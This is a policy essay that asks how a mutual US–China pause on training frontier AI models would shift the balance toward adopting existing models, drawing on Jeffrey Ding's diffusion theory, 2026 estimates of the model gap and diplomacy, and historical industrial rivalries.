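# Adoption of Existing AI as the US–China Balance During a Training Pause

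## What a training pause would stop and what it would leave running

A training pause would be an agreement between the United States and China, the two leading countries in artificial intelligence, to stop training models more capable than those that already exist. Everyone could go on using the existing models. People who favour slowing AI development mostly do so for safety, because they want testing, oversight and law to catch up with the technology. A pause would also change the rivalry between the two countries, whose governments both treat AI as a source of economic and military power. Neither could build a better model, but each could still try to get more out of the models it had by using them in more factories, offices, hospitals and military units. Economists call this spread of a technology among its possible users adoption, or diffusion.

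No training pause is in force, although some laboratories suspended parts of their own training for a few weeks during 2026. Claims about what a pause would do are therefore inferences, and they depend largely on the technical question of which activities count as training.

### Training and inference

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training sets those values. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next word fragment throughout a large body of text, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its error. In the second stage, post-training, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a human rater or an automatic check scores the attempts, and the weights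 shift towards whatever produced the better scores. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI models, estimates that training R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, is about sixteen times larger.

Inference is running the finished model. The weights stay fixed while the model generates an answer to a user's request, piece by piece. One answer costs almost nothing compared with the training run, but the provider pays for every request, so the total cost grows with adoption. Training and inference both use compute, the processing capacity of the chips, and much of the hardware that trains a model can also run one.

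A training pause would not stop inference. Providers could sign up new customers and add chips to serve them. They could also keep cutting prices, because engineers can make an existing model cheaper to run by storing its weights at lower numerical precision, processing many users' requests together on a chip, or moving the model to newer hardware. Price already matters between models of similar quality. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it cost 40% less than the American company Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which it had overtaken in one public ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

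Most of the work of adopting AI happens outside the model. A bank that wants a model to handle loan files has to connect it to the bank's records, decide which files it may read or change, build checks for its mistakes, and teach loan officers when to overrule it. None of this requires training a better model, so it could continue for years into a pause.

### The grey zone

Developers keep changing a model after its first release, and a treaty would have to specify which of those changes it forbids. Even the companies that want to slow down have not agreed on what to measure. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raises three possible measures: the capabilities a model reaches, the compute a developer uses, and how a company divides its resources between deploying current models and building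 new ones.

Fine-tuning shows why the choice matters. It means training a finished model a little further on specialised material, such as a hospital's discharge letters or a manufacturer's fault reports. This is literally training, since the weights change, but it uses a small fraction of the original compute and usually serves to fit the model to a job. A ban on fine-tuning would also be harder to enforce on Chinese models than on American ones. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, as Epoch AI notes, which means that their developers publish the parameters and anyone with the hardware can adapt them. The leading American models remain closed, and customers reach them through a handful of companies, which inspectors could watch far more easily than everyone who has downloaded a Chinese model.

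Further reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because it can add a good deal of general ability to an existing model. Alibaba released its Qwen3-235B model in April 2025 and a new reasoning version of the same size in July. Epoch AI estimates the same training compute for both, yet the score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, rose from about 139 to about 145. That gain is about three quarters of the average gap between the best open-weight and the best closed models since January 2026, which Epoch puts at 8 points. Epoch's entries do not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from other changes Alibaba may have made, so the example gives only a rough idea of how much a finished model can still improve.

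Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A company can distil its own large model into a small one that costs little to run on a factory machine, which looks like adoption, or distil a competitor's model, which looks like catching up. An essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that Chinese laboratories have gained most from American models in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software with little supervision. Such copying is hard to prevent because, even if an American company hides its model's reasoning, customers still see the edits and test commands, and a rival can run the tests to find out which outputs are worth training on. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its countermeasures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. During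 a mutual pause, American models would stop improving but would still be available to copy.

Programmers can improve AI agents without training a model. An agent is a model that ordinary software runs in a loop. At each step the model proposes an action, such as opening a file, and the software carries it out and returns the result. If programmers improve that software, for instance by giving it a longer record of past steps or a way to undo mistakes, the same weights will complete harder tasks. A rule about training runs would not cover these improvements, but a rule about capabilities would, so a model could cross the forbidden threshold even though nobody had trained anything.

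Suppose the treaty forbade any change to the weights of a capable model after an agreed date. "Existing AI" would then mean a fixed list of models. The gap between the best American and the best Chinese model would stay roughly where it was on that date, and the two countries would compete on price, on the software around the models and on how well organisations used them. Some users would lose a lot, because fine-tuning is one way a firm makes a general model reliable enough for its own work. Even rounding the weights to make a model run faster would count as a change, so negotiators would need an exception for it.

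A loose treaty might forbid only new pretraining runs above a certain size. "Existing AI" would then include any improvements developers could still make to the models they had, and capability would keep rising for a time, though nobody knows how far. China, as the country behind, would probably gain more from this because it could keep learning from the United States, which would no longer be pulling further ahead. On capability alone, the United States would therefore be better off with a strict definition.

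Applying the cut-off date requires deciding whether a model exists once a laboratory has trained it or only once the public can use it. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it. If such unreleased models counted as existing, American companies could release better products months after a pause began.

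Inspectors would also have to detect violations. A large pretraining run uses many chips for a long time, but a fine-tuning job may need only a few, so the strict treaty, which covers both, would be harder to police. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed embedded evaluators, independent outsiders with access to a company's internal models, logs and communications. Singer cautions that the science of verification is still young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

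### Mutual halts, one-sided pacing and delayed releases

Calls to "slow AI down" cover policies that would affect the US–China balance in quite different ways. Pacing means slowing the development of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, without stopping it. A government could pace its own labs by limiting the compute they use for new models or their use of AI to automate AI research.

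The ChinaTalk writer concludes that if the United States did this alone, it would give up part of its lead but probably not lose it. The writer reasons that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the previous step. If the multiple were ten, for example, a laboratory that gave up half its compute would fall back by only about a third of a step. China's shortage of chips would also limit how fast it could exploit the opening.

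Under a release delay, laboratories keep training at full speed but hold each finished model back longer for testing. The ChinaTalk writer does not count this as pacing, since capabilities keep growing inside the companies, and expects the United States to lose little of its true lead. If learning from American models is worth about six months of progress to Chinese laboratories, a six-month delay denies them about six months of new models to learn from. This argument depends on an estimate of how much Chinese progress comes from following American models, and the evidence for that estimate is thin. A delay would also slow adoption in the United States, because American firms would wait longer for each better model.

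Under either policy, frontier AI keeps advancing, and a country can still pull ahead by inventing something better. A mutual halt prevents both countries from pulling ahead this way, so it is the case examined here. From here on, "training pause" means a halt that binds both countries.

### The distance between American and Chinese models

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Epoch takes the best Chinese model on each day, finds the last date on which the leading American model scored no higher (treating scores within one point as equal), and counts the time in between. The gap has ranged from four months to fourteen, and was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. Epoch's list of models and its remark that no Chinese model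 had yet passed OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 both appear to extend only to December 2025, so the average describes the period before 2026 better than the present.

Epoch dates models by their public release, which may understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while there is some evidence that Chinese laboratories rush to release theirs. The ChinaTalk writer adds two months to account for this, a personal estimate that would make the gap about nine months. The same essay cites IFP, an American think tank, which infers from the two countries' compute that the lead would be about thirteen months if Chinese laboratories could not copy American models. IFP estimates that distillation closes about half of that gap.

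Readings from 2026 mostly point the other way, towards a smaller gap:

- In April the US government's AI testing centre judged that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the leading American systems, as Axios reported. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, Axios suggested that this cushion might have collapsed.
- The UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models level with closed ones released four to seven months earlier, against six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV. It tested only cyber tasks.
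- Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. This compares ways of releasing models, and serves as a rough check on the national gap only because most leading Chinese models are open-weight.

The ranking behind the Kimi story is the weakest of the three. Arena, which publishes it, asks users which of two answers they prefer, and people can prefer a model's answers even if it can't do harder work. The other two are sounder but narrow. Most of the estimates put China four to nine months behind, which implies that it would enter a pause with models about as good as those American firms had been using less than a year earlier.

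### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

The current talks date from a May 2026 summit in Beijing, where Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the two countries particularly wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, TAG24 reported.

The idea of slowing down came from industry. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower frontier development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. His remarks, as reported by the state news agency Xinhua in *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), do not mention a slowdown,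 though Leicht and Singer take them as a rejection of the idea.

Amodei had also urged Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. According to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), the state-run *Global Times* dismissed the essay as a veiled call to contain China. Beijing was thus rejecting a slowdown tied to export controls, so its response is weaker evidence of how it would answer an offer on equal terms. Singer thinks its position may well change if Chinese companies begin to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

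Trump's refusal was plainer. He and Xi met again in Washington in late September and agreed to hold an AI dialogue by November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify. According to the CBS News report *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump then told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed a lead of at least a year. That is longer than any of the 2026 measurements suggest.

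Bessent described the purpose of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents, and said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. His reported remarks include no commitment to slow down.

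Six days later Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and on 19 November the two leaders met in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that both favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, and Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

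A pause would require far more than this. Before the summit, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Neither government announced anything in Shenzhen to suggest otherwise. The leaders were next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

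## Why diffusion theory puts adoption ahead of invention

Scholars of international politics disagree about how technology makes a country powerful, and the importance of a contest over the use of existing models depends on the answer. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks use matters most. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that after past technological revolutions, the leading economy was the one that spread the key technology most widely at home, whether or not it had led in inventing it.

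### How an invention raises national output

Ding's theory covers general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer. These technologies have plenty of room to improve, can be used in most sectors, and combine with other technologies to make further inventions possible. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* (2024), he contrasts AI with electric cars, which are not a general-purpose technology. AI is changing the electric car industry, for example by predicting when vehicles need maintenance, but better electric cars do nothing for AI.

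These technologies matter for productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from its labour and capital, because many industries can use them. An invention that doubles output in an industry making up 1% of the economy raises national output by about 1%. An invention that adds only 5% to output, but does so in industries making up 60% of the economy, raises national output by 3%.

Such broad gains arrive slowly. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), Ding said that if AI followed the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies, its effect on national productivity growth might not appear for four decades. Counting from the deep-learning advances of the 2010s, that would be around 2050.

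Much of the delay comes from the firms that use the technology. A firm seldom gains much by adding a new tool to its old way of working, so it has to redesign jobs, retrain staff and rebuild its procedures, usually by trial and error. Ding gives an example in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a 2026 issue of his ChinAI newsletter. Three engineers at OpenAI set out to build a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their main job changed from programming to designing the agents' environment, setting their incentives and building feedback loops to monitor them. Ding reasons that if a small team at an AI company had to reorganise this much, a whole economy will need a long time. The example shows what the adjustment involves, but one team's experience isn't enough to estimate how many years a bank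 or a ministry would take.

Ding also doubts that one country can monopolize inventions in a field as broad as AI. In his testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), he cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in high-income countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. If knowledge spreads that easily, countries will differ mainly in how well they absorb it. But the estimate covers rich countries, most of them now allies, so it may overstate how easily knowledge spreads between rivals that restrict exports to each other.

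Since every firm has to adjust for itself, a country needs many people who know how to do it. Ding calls the education, training and professional links that widen this pool "skill infrastructure." It relieves shortages of engineers and carries information between the developers of a technology and the firms that apply it. A government following this reasoning would focus less on producing a few brilliant researchers and more on training many competent AI engineers, for instance at community colleges, and would strengthen the links between universities and industry. Ding suggested to Stanford HAI that governments could give small firms vouchers to buy help from universities or leading companies.

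The theory is least precise about which institutions let a country capture the gains. In *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want him to specify these institutions in advance instead of inferring them from which countries succeeded. Ding concedes that he does not do this. He replies that the form has changed, from night lectures for mechanics in the First Industrial Revolution to computer science degrees in the Third, and only the function has stayed the same. Anyone who applies the theory to AI therefore has to guess what the equivalent is this time. If it is something other than engineering degrees, such as on-the-job training in firms that already use AI heavily, the forecast might favour a different country.

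### The quarrel with leading-sector theory

The rival account is leading-sector theory. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book, cites the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of the theory, which is that great powers have risen to dominance through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors. A leading sector is a new, very fast-growing industry, such as cotton textiles in the early nineteenth century or chemicals in the late nineteenth.

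In Ding's diffusion theory, a new technology barely changes national growth at first. A country gains its advantage later, as the technology spreads and produces moderate gains in many industries at once. Leading-sector theory instead places the gains early, while a new industry is growing explosively. It holds that a country wins its advantage by inventing first and keeping rivals from copying, and that a handful of industries produce most of the extra growth.

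If leading-sector theory is right, a training pause would suspend the contest that matters, which is to build the best models, and the country ahead on the cut-off date would keep its advantage for as long as the pause held. That would favour the United States, although most of the 2026 estimates put its lead at four to nine months, which is hardly a near-monopoly. If diffusion theory is right, the contest that matters is over adoption, and it would continue during the pause.

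The two theories overlap because, as Ding told the senators, invention and adoption often go together. The country that pioneers a method has a head start in spreading it, and outsiders struggle to absorb a technology without the practical know-how that grew up around it. Both points favour the United States, where the leading models come from. But latecomers sometimes adopt faster than pioneers, and schools, trade and institutions all affect the pace. Ding's theory adds most when a country's abilities to invent and to adopt differ, and he believes China invents far better than it adopts. He also cites a study in which research spending and patenting tracked later productivity less closely than measures of how widely information about new products and processes circulated.

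Drezner finds Ding persuasive about the past but objects that nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding replies in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues that researchers can make a fair attempt, for example by counting how many patent fields use a technology's vocabulary. AI seems more likely than most technologies to prove general-purpose. But if its large gains stayed within software, it would look more like a leading sector than like electricity, and adoption in the rest of the economy would matter much less.

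### What the theory does not cover

Ding told the senators that his argument concerns long-run economic growth and has "less bearing" on other ways in which AI could affect national security. He accepted that assessments centred on innovation may rightly come first when the concern is prestige, control over global supply chains or military power. He added that even an army can be quick to field a new system and slow to adopt it throughout its units. In a podcast interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said his book asks only how technology, if it drove Britain's rise, made the country the leader in productivity, and does not try to explain in general why Britain became a great power.

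These limits matter because many people who fear losing the AI race to China are worried about something other than growth. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company Anthropic, focuses on automated repression, cyberattacks and weapons. Spreading AI faster through hospitals and accounting firms would not address those fears, at least not for many years. Someone could accept all of Ding's findings about productivity and still think a few months' lead in finding software vulnerabilities is very valuable.

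National power also depends on size. David Kang, another contributor to the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, points out that China has four times the American population and so could match the American economy with a quarter of American output per person. Ding replies that a large population also brings high welfare and internal security costs, and that a better measure of power combines total output with output per person. By his figures, the Chinese economy is about 65% the size of the American one, so on his measure China still needs large gains in efficiency. Using AI more widely is one way to get them.

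### Four conditions for a pause to favour the better adopter

Ding did not write his theory with a pause in mind. It implies that a pause would shift the balance towards the better adopter only if four further things are true.

Existing models have to be useful enough that spreading them would make a real difference, and some evidence suggests they are. Anthropic says that, with access to its Mythos Preview model, the Firefox browser's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, argues that "good enough" models already work at scale, and that Chinese models released around the 2026 Lunar New Year scored within a few percent of the American leaders at about a tenth of the price. But Anthropic is describing its own product, and software is an unusually easy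 case because a programmer can quickly test whether a fix works, while a doctor or a judge usually can't test a decision that way. Drezner wrote in October 2025 that the value AI adds as it spreads was still unclear. The condition probably holds for software and routine office work, but there is much less evidence for other kinds of work.

Use must also be far from saturated, since two countries that had both adopted AI as far as they could would have little left to compete over. This is the safest of the four conditions to assume. Ding told Stanford HAI that only 3% of American firms in a 2018 survey were adopting AI, and that the gap between the first firms to use a technology and the rest of the economy was widening. In 2023 he still thought AI was at an early stage of its spread. Far more firms use AI now, but most surveys count a company as a user even if its staff only draft emails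 with a chatbot. Ding expects the large gains to come from the kind of reorganisation that OpenAI's three engineers went through, and few firms can have completed it.

However, a model that never improves can do only so many jobs reliably, so the gains from adopting it have a ceiling. Unless a slower country had worse models or worse-organised firms, it would reach the same ceiling later, and the quicker country's advantage would shrink towards the end of a long pause. The quicker country would be left mainly with the extra output it had produced in the meantime.

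A pause in training could either slow or speed the adoption of existing AI. Anthropic calls model capability a primary driver of adoption. If it is right, a pause could slow the spread of AI in both countries, because many firms that found today's models inadequate would have no reason to look again. But constant improvement can also hold firms back. Graylin reports that among users of Cursor, a coding tool, the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025. A company that spends a year building its procedures around one model may find that a new one makes much of that work unnecessary, so it has reason to wait. A pause would remove that reason if managers expected it to last. If they expected better models in six months, they would still have reason to put off large projects.

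Nobody can settle whether a pause would slow or speed adoption without observing one. Records of whether firms expand their use of AI in steps after each major release, or steadily regardless, would be useful indirect evidence. I don't know which effect would be stronger, but the two could easily work on different firms. Small companies that buy finished software might wait for better products, while large ones might welcome the time to rebuild.

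Finally, the pause would have to last long enough for a slow process to matter, and this condition is the hardest to meet. The laboratories' own suspensions in 2026 lasted only weeks, and Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that the slowdown Amodei proposes would not halt training. Adoption is decisive in Ding's theory because it is slow, but if AI's gains really take four decades to appear, a two-year pause would cover a twentieth of the process, and differences in adoption over those two years would barely show in national output.

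A short pause could still matter if it had lasting effects. Drezner complains that if Ding is right, shifts in power begin decades before anyone sees them, which makes the theory awkward for politicians. Two years in which a government retrained its engineers, or its firms learned to reorganise around AI, might therefore bring benefits long afterwards. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, since a firm can reach a model over the internet without rewiring a building. Faster spread would make a short pause more important, but it would also weaken the historical pattern that is the main reason for believing the theory.

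### The objection that a lead could compound

Ding's argument relies on followers being able to catch up with inventors. AI might break that pattern, because a good enough model can help build a better one. Anthropic argues that a company with more compute can run more experiments and so find more improvements to its algorithms, and that as models take over more of the research, each generation speeds up work on the next. An advantage in chips would then become a lasting advantage in AI. Anthropic estimates that the United States might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the gaps in its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. It also claims that a government could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years".

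Suppose China follows the same path as the United States seven months later, and models improve by one point of ability a month. The gap is seven points. Now suppose automated research raises the pace to four points a month, first in the United States and then in China when its models reach the same level. Once both countries are improving at the faster pace, China is still seven months behind, but the gap is 28 points. Automated research by itself therefore widens the gap in ability without lengthening the delay. To lengthen the delay as well, the leader needs something the follower lacks, such as more chips, which is why Anthropic puts so much weight on export controls.

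In a reply in ChinAI, Ding says his book found that more than ten general-purpose technologies spread slowly, and that electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than striking new weapons. He grants that AI could be different if it speeds up its own improvement, but he cites OpenAI's three engineers as a sign that organisations will still adjust slowly. His reply answers the claim about weeks better than the claim about compounding. An economy could take decades to absorb AI while one laboratory's models pulled further ahead, and slow adoption would not help the follower if those models could do valuable research with few people involved. Wei and Solingen raise a similar doubt when they ask whether AI is an exception, because it might drive its own spread by replacing workers.

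Graylin argues more directly against the idea of a decisive lead. He says AI has no finish line and software advantages do not last. Even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. He estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by two to three months, down from 12 to 14, even though export controls tightened over that period. Most other estimates of the gap are larger, but most from 2026 also show it narrowing. If the lead had begun to compound, the gap should be widening.

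Anthropic attributes the narrowing to Chinese companies smuggling chips, renting them abroad and copying American models, all of which it says could be stopped. ChinaTalk compares the Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who keeps up with less effort by riding close behind the leader. They can use methods that American companies have already proven. The record so far therefore shows that a lead doesn't compound while followers can copy, but not what would happen if they couldn't. Anthropic's paper concedes a good deal to Ding's side. It says there is no finish line, and that China could gain advantages that outweighed the difference in quality if it put slightly weaker models to work faster and more effectively.

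If a pause held, models could still suggest new algorithms, but nobody could train the successor that would speed up the next round of research, so the gains would not compound. Ding's theory assumes that no country can keep a general-purpose technology to itself for long. That assumption might fail for AI in an open race, as he partly concedes. It is more likely to hold during a pause, because the leader could no longer get too far ahead for others to catch up. In this respect, the theory fits a pause better than the race it was meant to describe.

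The date of the pause would matter, though. In the example above, China is seven months behind throughout, but a pause that began before research sped up would freeze a gap of seven points, and one that began afterwards would freeze a gap of 28. If the American models could by then do work that the Chinese ones couldn't, skill in adoption would not make up the difference. A pause could also merely postpone the problem. Researchers could keep collecting ideas they weren't allowed to try at scale, and companies could keep buying chips, so the leader might pull away quickly once training resumed.

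Chips would also matter during a pause. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. He argues that this lets the country run more AI researchers and experiments, and also more AI workers throughout the economy and, if needed, the military. A training pause would remove most of the benefit to research but not the benefit to deployment, and American companies could even move chips from training to inference. A country can be good at adoption in Ding's sense, with plenty of engineers and willing firms, and still lack the hardware to serve them. Ding's historical argument puts much less weight on hardware shortages than on skills, but such a shortage could favour the United States in a pause even if Chinese organisations proved better at using AI.

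Graylin's own proposal comes close to a pause. He borrows the stag hunt from game theory, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, either can catch a hare alone, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. In his version the stag is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and the hares are the practical uses of existing AI. He thinks the United States is pursuing superintelligence alone while China benefits from practical uses, and he wants both countries to concentrate on practical uses first and pursue superintelligence together later. The analogy assumes that a country pursuing superintelligence alone will fail. People who believe that a lead in AI compounds think such a country might succeed and keep all the gains, so the proposal appeals to them only if each country can check that the other isn't pursuing superintelligence.

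### The objection that use improves the technology

A pause creates a difficulty for diffusion theory. By definition, a general-purpose technology keeps improving, and much of the improvement comes from its users. For example, a hospital finds that a model misreads a certain kind of form, the developer corrects the fault, and the better version attracts other hospitals. Ding told China Leadership Monitor that skill institutions help a technology spread partly because they carry this kind of information between developers and users. During a pause, developers would still get this information but could no longer use it to train better models.

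How much this would slow adoption depends on how strict the treaty was. If it froze the weights, users would have to work around each fault with software, instructions and human checks. Some faults would remain, and the industries with the least tolerance for error might never adopt AI. Under a looser treaty, much of the exchange between users and developers would continue through fine-tuning, and China might benefit more than the United States because its models are mostly open-weight. Graylin counts more than 180,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen series. Many are probably of little use, but the number gives some idea of how many people could keep improving Chinese models during a loose pause. American companies would have to do most of that work themselves or open up their models to customers.

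The objection therefore weakens Ding's estimate of the size of the gains more than his account of who would get them. AI that stopped improving would add less to either economy, and the gains would run out sooner, but firms would still need engineers and new procedures to obtain them. Improvement might also resume when the pause ended. By then the country with more users would have a longer record of where the models failed and what people wanted from them, and its laboratories could train on that record first.

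## What past industrial revolutions show

Ding's argument that adoption decides economic leadership rests mainly on three historical rivalries. For each, his doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), examines when the economic gains arrived, how many industries shared in them, and whether the winner had led in inventing the technology or in spreading it. It then examines whether the winner had trained the people needed for the technology. It also considers two other explanations: that foreign threats push governments to modernise, and that different kinds of capitalism suit different kinds of innovation.

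| Period | Technology that spread | Where it began | Fast-growing industry and its leader | Fastest adopter | Where people learned the skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1780–1840 | Iron machinery | Britain | Cotton textiles (Britain) | Britain | Mechanics' institutes, evening lectures |
| 1870–1913 | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | Largely Britain | Chemicals (Germany) | United States | Land-grant colleges, technical institutes |
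| About 1960–2000 | Computers | Mainly the United States | Consumer electronics and semiconductors (Japan) | United States | Computer science degrees |

### Britain's rise

Britain pulled ahead of the Netherlands and France in productivity during the First Industrial Revolution. Leading-sector theorists credit cotton, but Ding gives more weight to iron machinery because so many industries could use it. In ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers* (2025), he attributes the machinery's spread less to famous inventors such as James Watt than to Britain's many competent engineers with some knowledge of applied mechanics. Many of them learned outside the universities, at mechanics' institutes and evening lectures. Trade associations then connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, according to Drezner's summary of the argument in his roundtable with colleagues.

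Britain's plentiful, accessible coal is the obvious alternative explanation for its lead. Ding answers that the Netherlands also had cheap coal by the time iron machinery began to spread, and still used the machines less. He says this applies less to France, so coal may explain part of Britain's lead over the French.

This rivalry is the least useful of the three for choosing between the theories. Britain built the machines first, dominated cotton and adopted machinery fastest, so either theory would have predicted its rise. Ding therefore has to rely on the timing and breadth of growth. If cotton had driven the British economy, growth should have jumped early and stayed close to textiles, but he thinks the surge came late and reached many industries.

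### America and Germany before 1914

The decades before the First World War are a better test, because Germany led the most scientific industry of the day but the United States gained more. German companies dominated the production and export of synthetic dyes, and American students went to German universities for doctorates in chemistry. Ding told ECIPE that the United States passed Britain in productivity but Germany never did.

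He attributes the American rise to machine tools, powered machines for cutting and shaping metal, and to the interchangeable parts they made possible. When every copy of a part is the same size, workers can assemble a rifle or sewing machine without filing each piece to fit. British engineers had built many of the early machine tools, but American manufacturers spread them more widely.

Something similar happened in chemistry. American universities, with MIT among the first, developed chemical engineering, a discipline built around general processes such as crystallisation. Graduates could apply these processes in oil refineries and food factories as well as dye works. The United States could therefore benefit greatly from chemistry without taking the dye industry from Germany.

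How badly Germany did depends on the measure. The abstract of Ding's thesis describes both America and Germany as overtaking Britain, and Germany had roughly caught up in total output by 1913. Productivity is a reasonable measure for a theory about efficiency, but someone more interested in total industrial strength could count German chemicals as evidence for leading-sector theory.

American engineers trained at technical schools such as MIT and the Stevens Institute and at land-grant colleges, which the states founded with income from federal land. Drezner criticizes Ding for leaving politics out of such accounts, as though countries made no choices and adoption created no losers. The land-grant colleges are a good example. President Buchanan vetoed a land-grant bill in 1859, and Congress passed a new version in 1862, after secession had removed most of the bill's southern opponents.

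In his reply to Drezner and colleagues, Ding agrees that the politics deserve more study and suggests why they are difficult. Training engineers helps many firms a little, so nobody lobbies hard for it, while a subsidy to one industry helps a few recipients a lot. He thinks decentralised systems of education and research may cope better because they can respond sooner to changes in the demand for skills. Wei and Solingen argue that governments sometimes block a technology deliberately, and cite the Trump administration's efforts against renewable energy. Ding's reply doesn't address deliberate obstruction.

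In 1862, Congress passed the Morrill Act to fund land-grant colleges, but the colleges needed decades to turn out engineers in large numbers. In a training pause of two or three years, the United States and China would have to compete mostly with the engineers they already had.

### Japan's challenge in computing

In the 1980s, American policymakers feared that Japan would become the leading economic power by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). Their fear was reasonable if leading-sector theory was right. In Ding's data, Japan's leading sectors grew faster than America's between 1960 and 1990, and Japan's output per person reached about 85% of the American level in the first half of the 1990s.

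Japan then stopped catching up. Ding argues that this was because American organisations adopted computers faster, and that the gap in computerisation widened during the 1990s, when American productivity boomed. Victor Seow, a historian of technology who also took part in the roundtable, says that computers did not change Japan's service industries deeply enough to raise national productivity. Ding attributes the difference between the two countries to skills, as American universities trained a wider pool of computer scientists and software engineers.

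Wei and Solingen think the case is valuable because leading-sector theory predicted a change of leadership that didn't happen. The case separates success in the fast-growing industries from success in using their products, which the British case doesn't. But the United States had also done most of the inventing, so the case is poor evidence that a country can win by adopting another country's technology.

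Kang doubts that computers had much to do with Japan's failure to match the American economy. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, he argues that Japan had too few people, only about a third as many as the United States. Ding's figure of about half is closer, since Japan had 124 million people in 1990 and the United States roughly 250 million. Even then, Japan would have needed twice America's output per person to match its total output. Ding replies that his subject is differences in productivity among great powers. Japan ranked among the top six on his combined measure of power, and its total output reached 71% of America's, which he considers a real challenge.

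Kang's other objection is that Japan was unwilling to reform. Its economy grew by only 0.97% a year between 1990 and 2019, and he calculates that it would have been almost $5 trillion larger had it grown by 3%. Ding's reply is about population and power and doesn't address this objection. The objection is serious because Japan's share and property prices collapsed at the start of the 1990s, and the slump would have held back measured productivity even if computers had been widely adopted. Weak adoption was probably one cause of the stagnation, but we can't tell from this case how large a cause. The case does support the narrower claim that dominating electronics was not enough to overtake the United States.

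### The Soviet Union

Ding also discusses the Soviet Union in *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, a ChinaTalk interview ("GPTs" here means general-purpose technologies). The country had strong science and launched the first satellite in 1957, but its civilian factories were much slower to use new methods. Soviet engineers were among the pioneers of continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into slabs, yet by the mid-1980s Soviet mills cast only a small part of their steel this way, while Japanese mills cast most of theirs.

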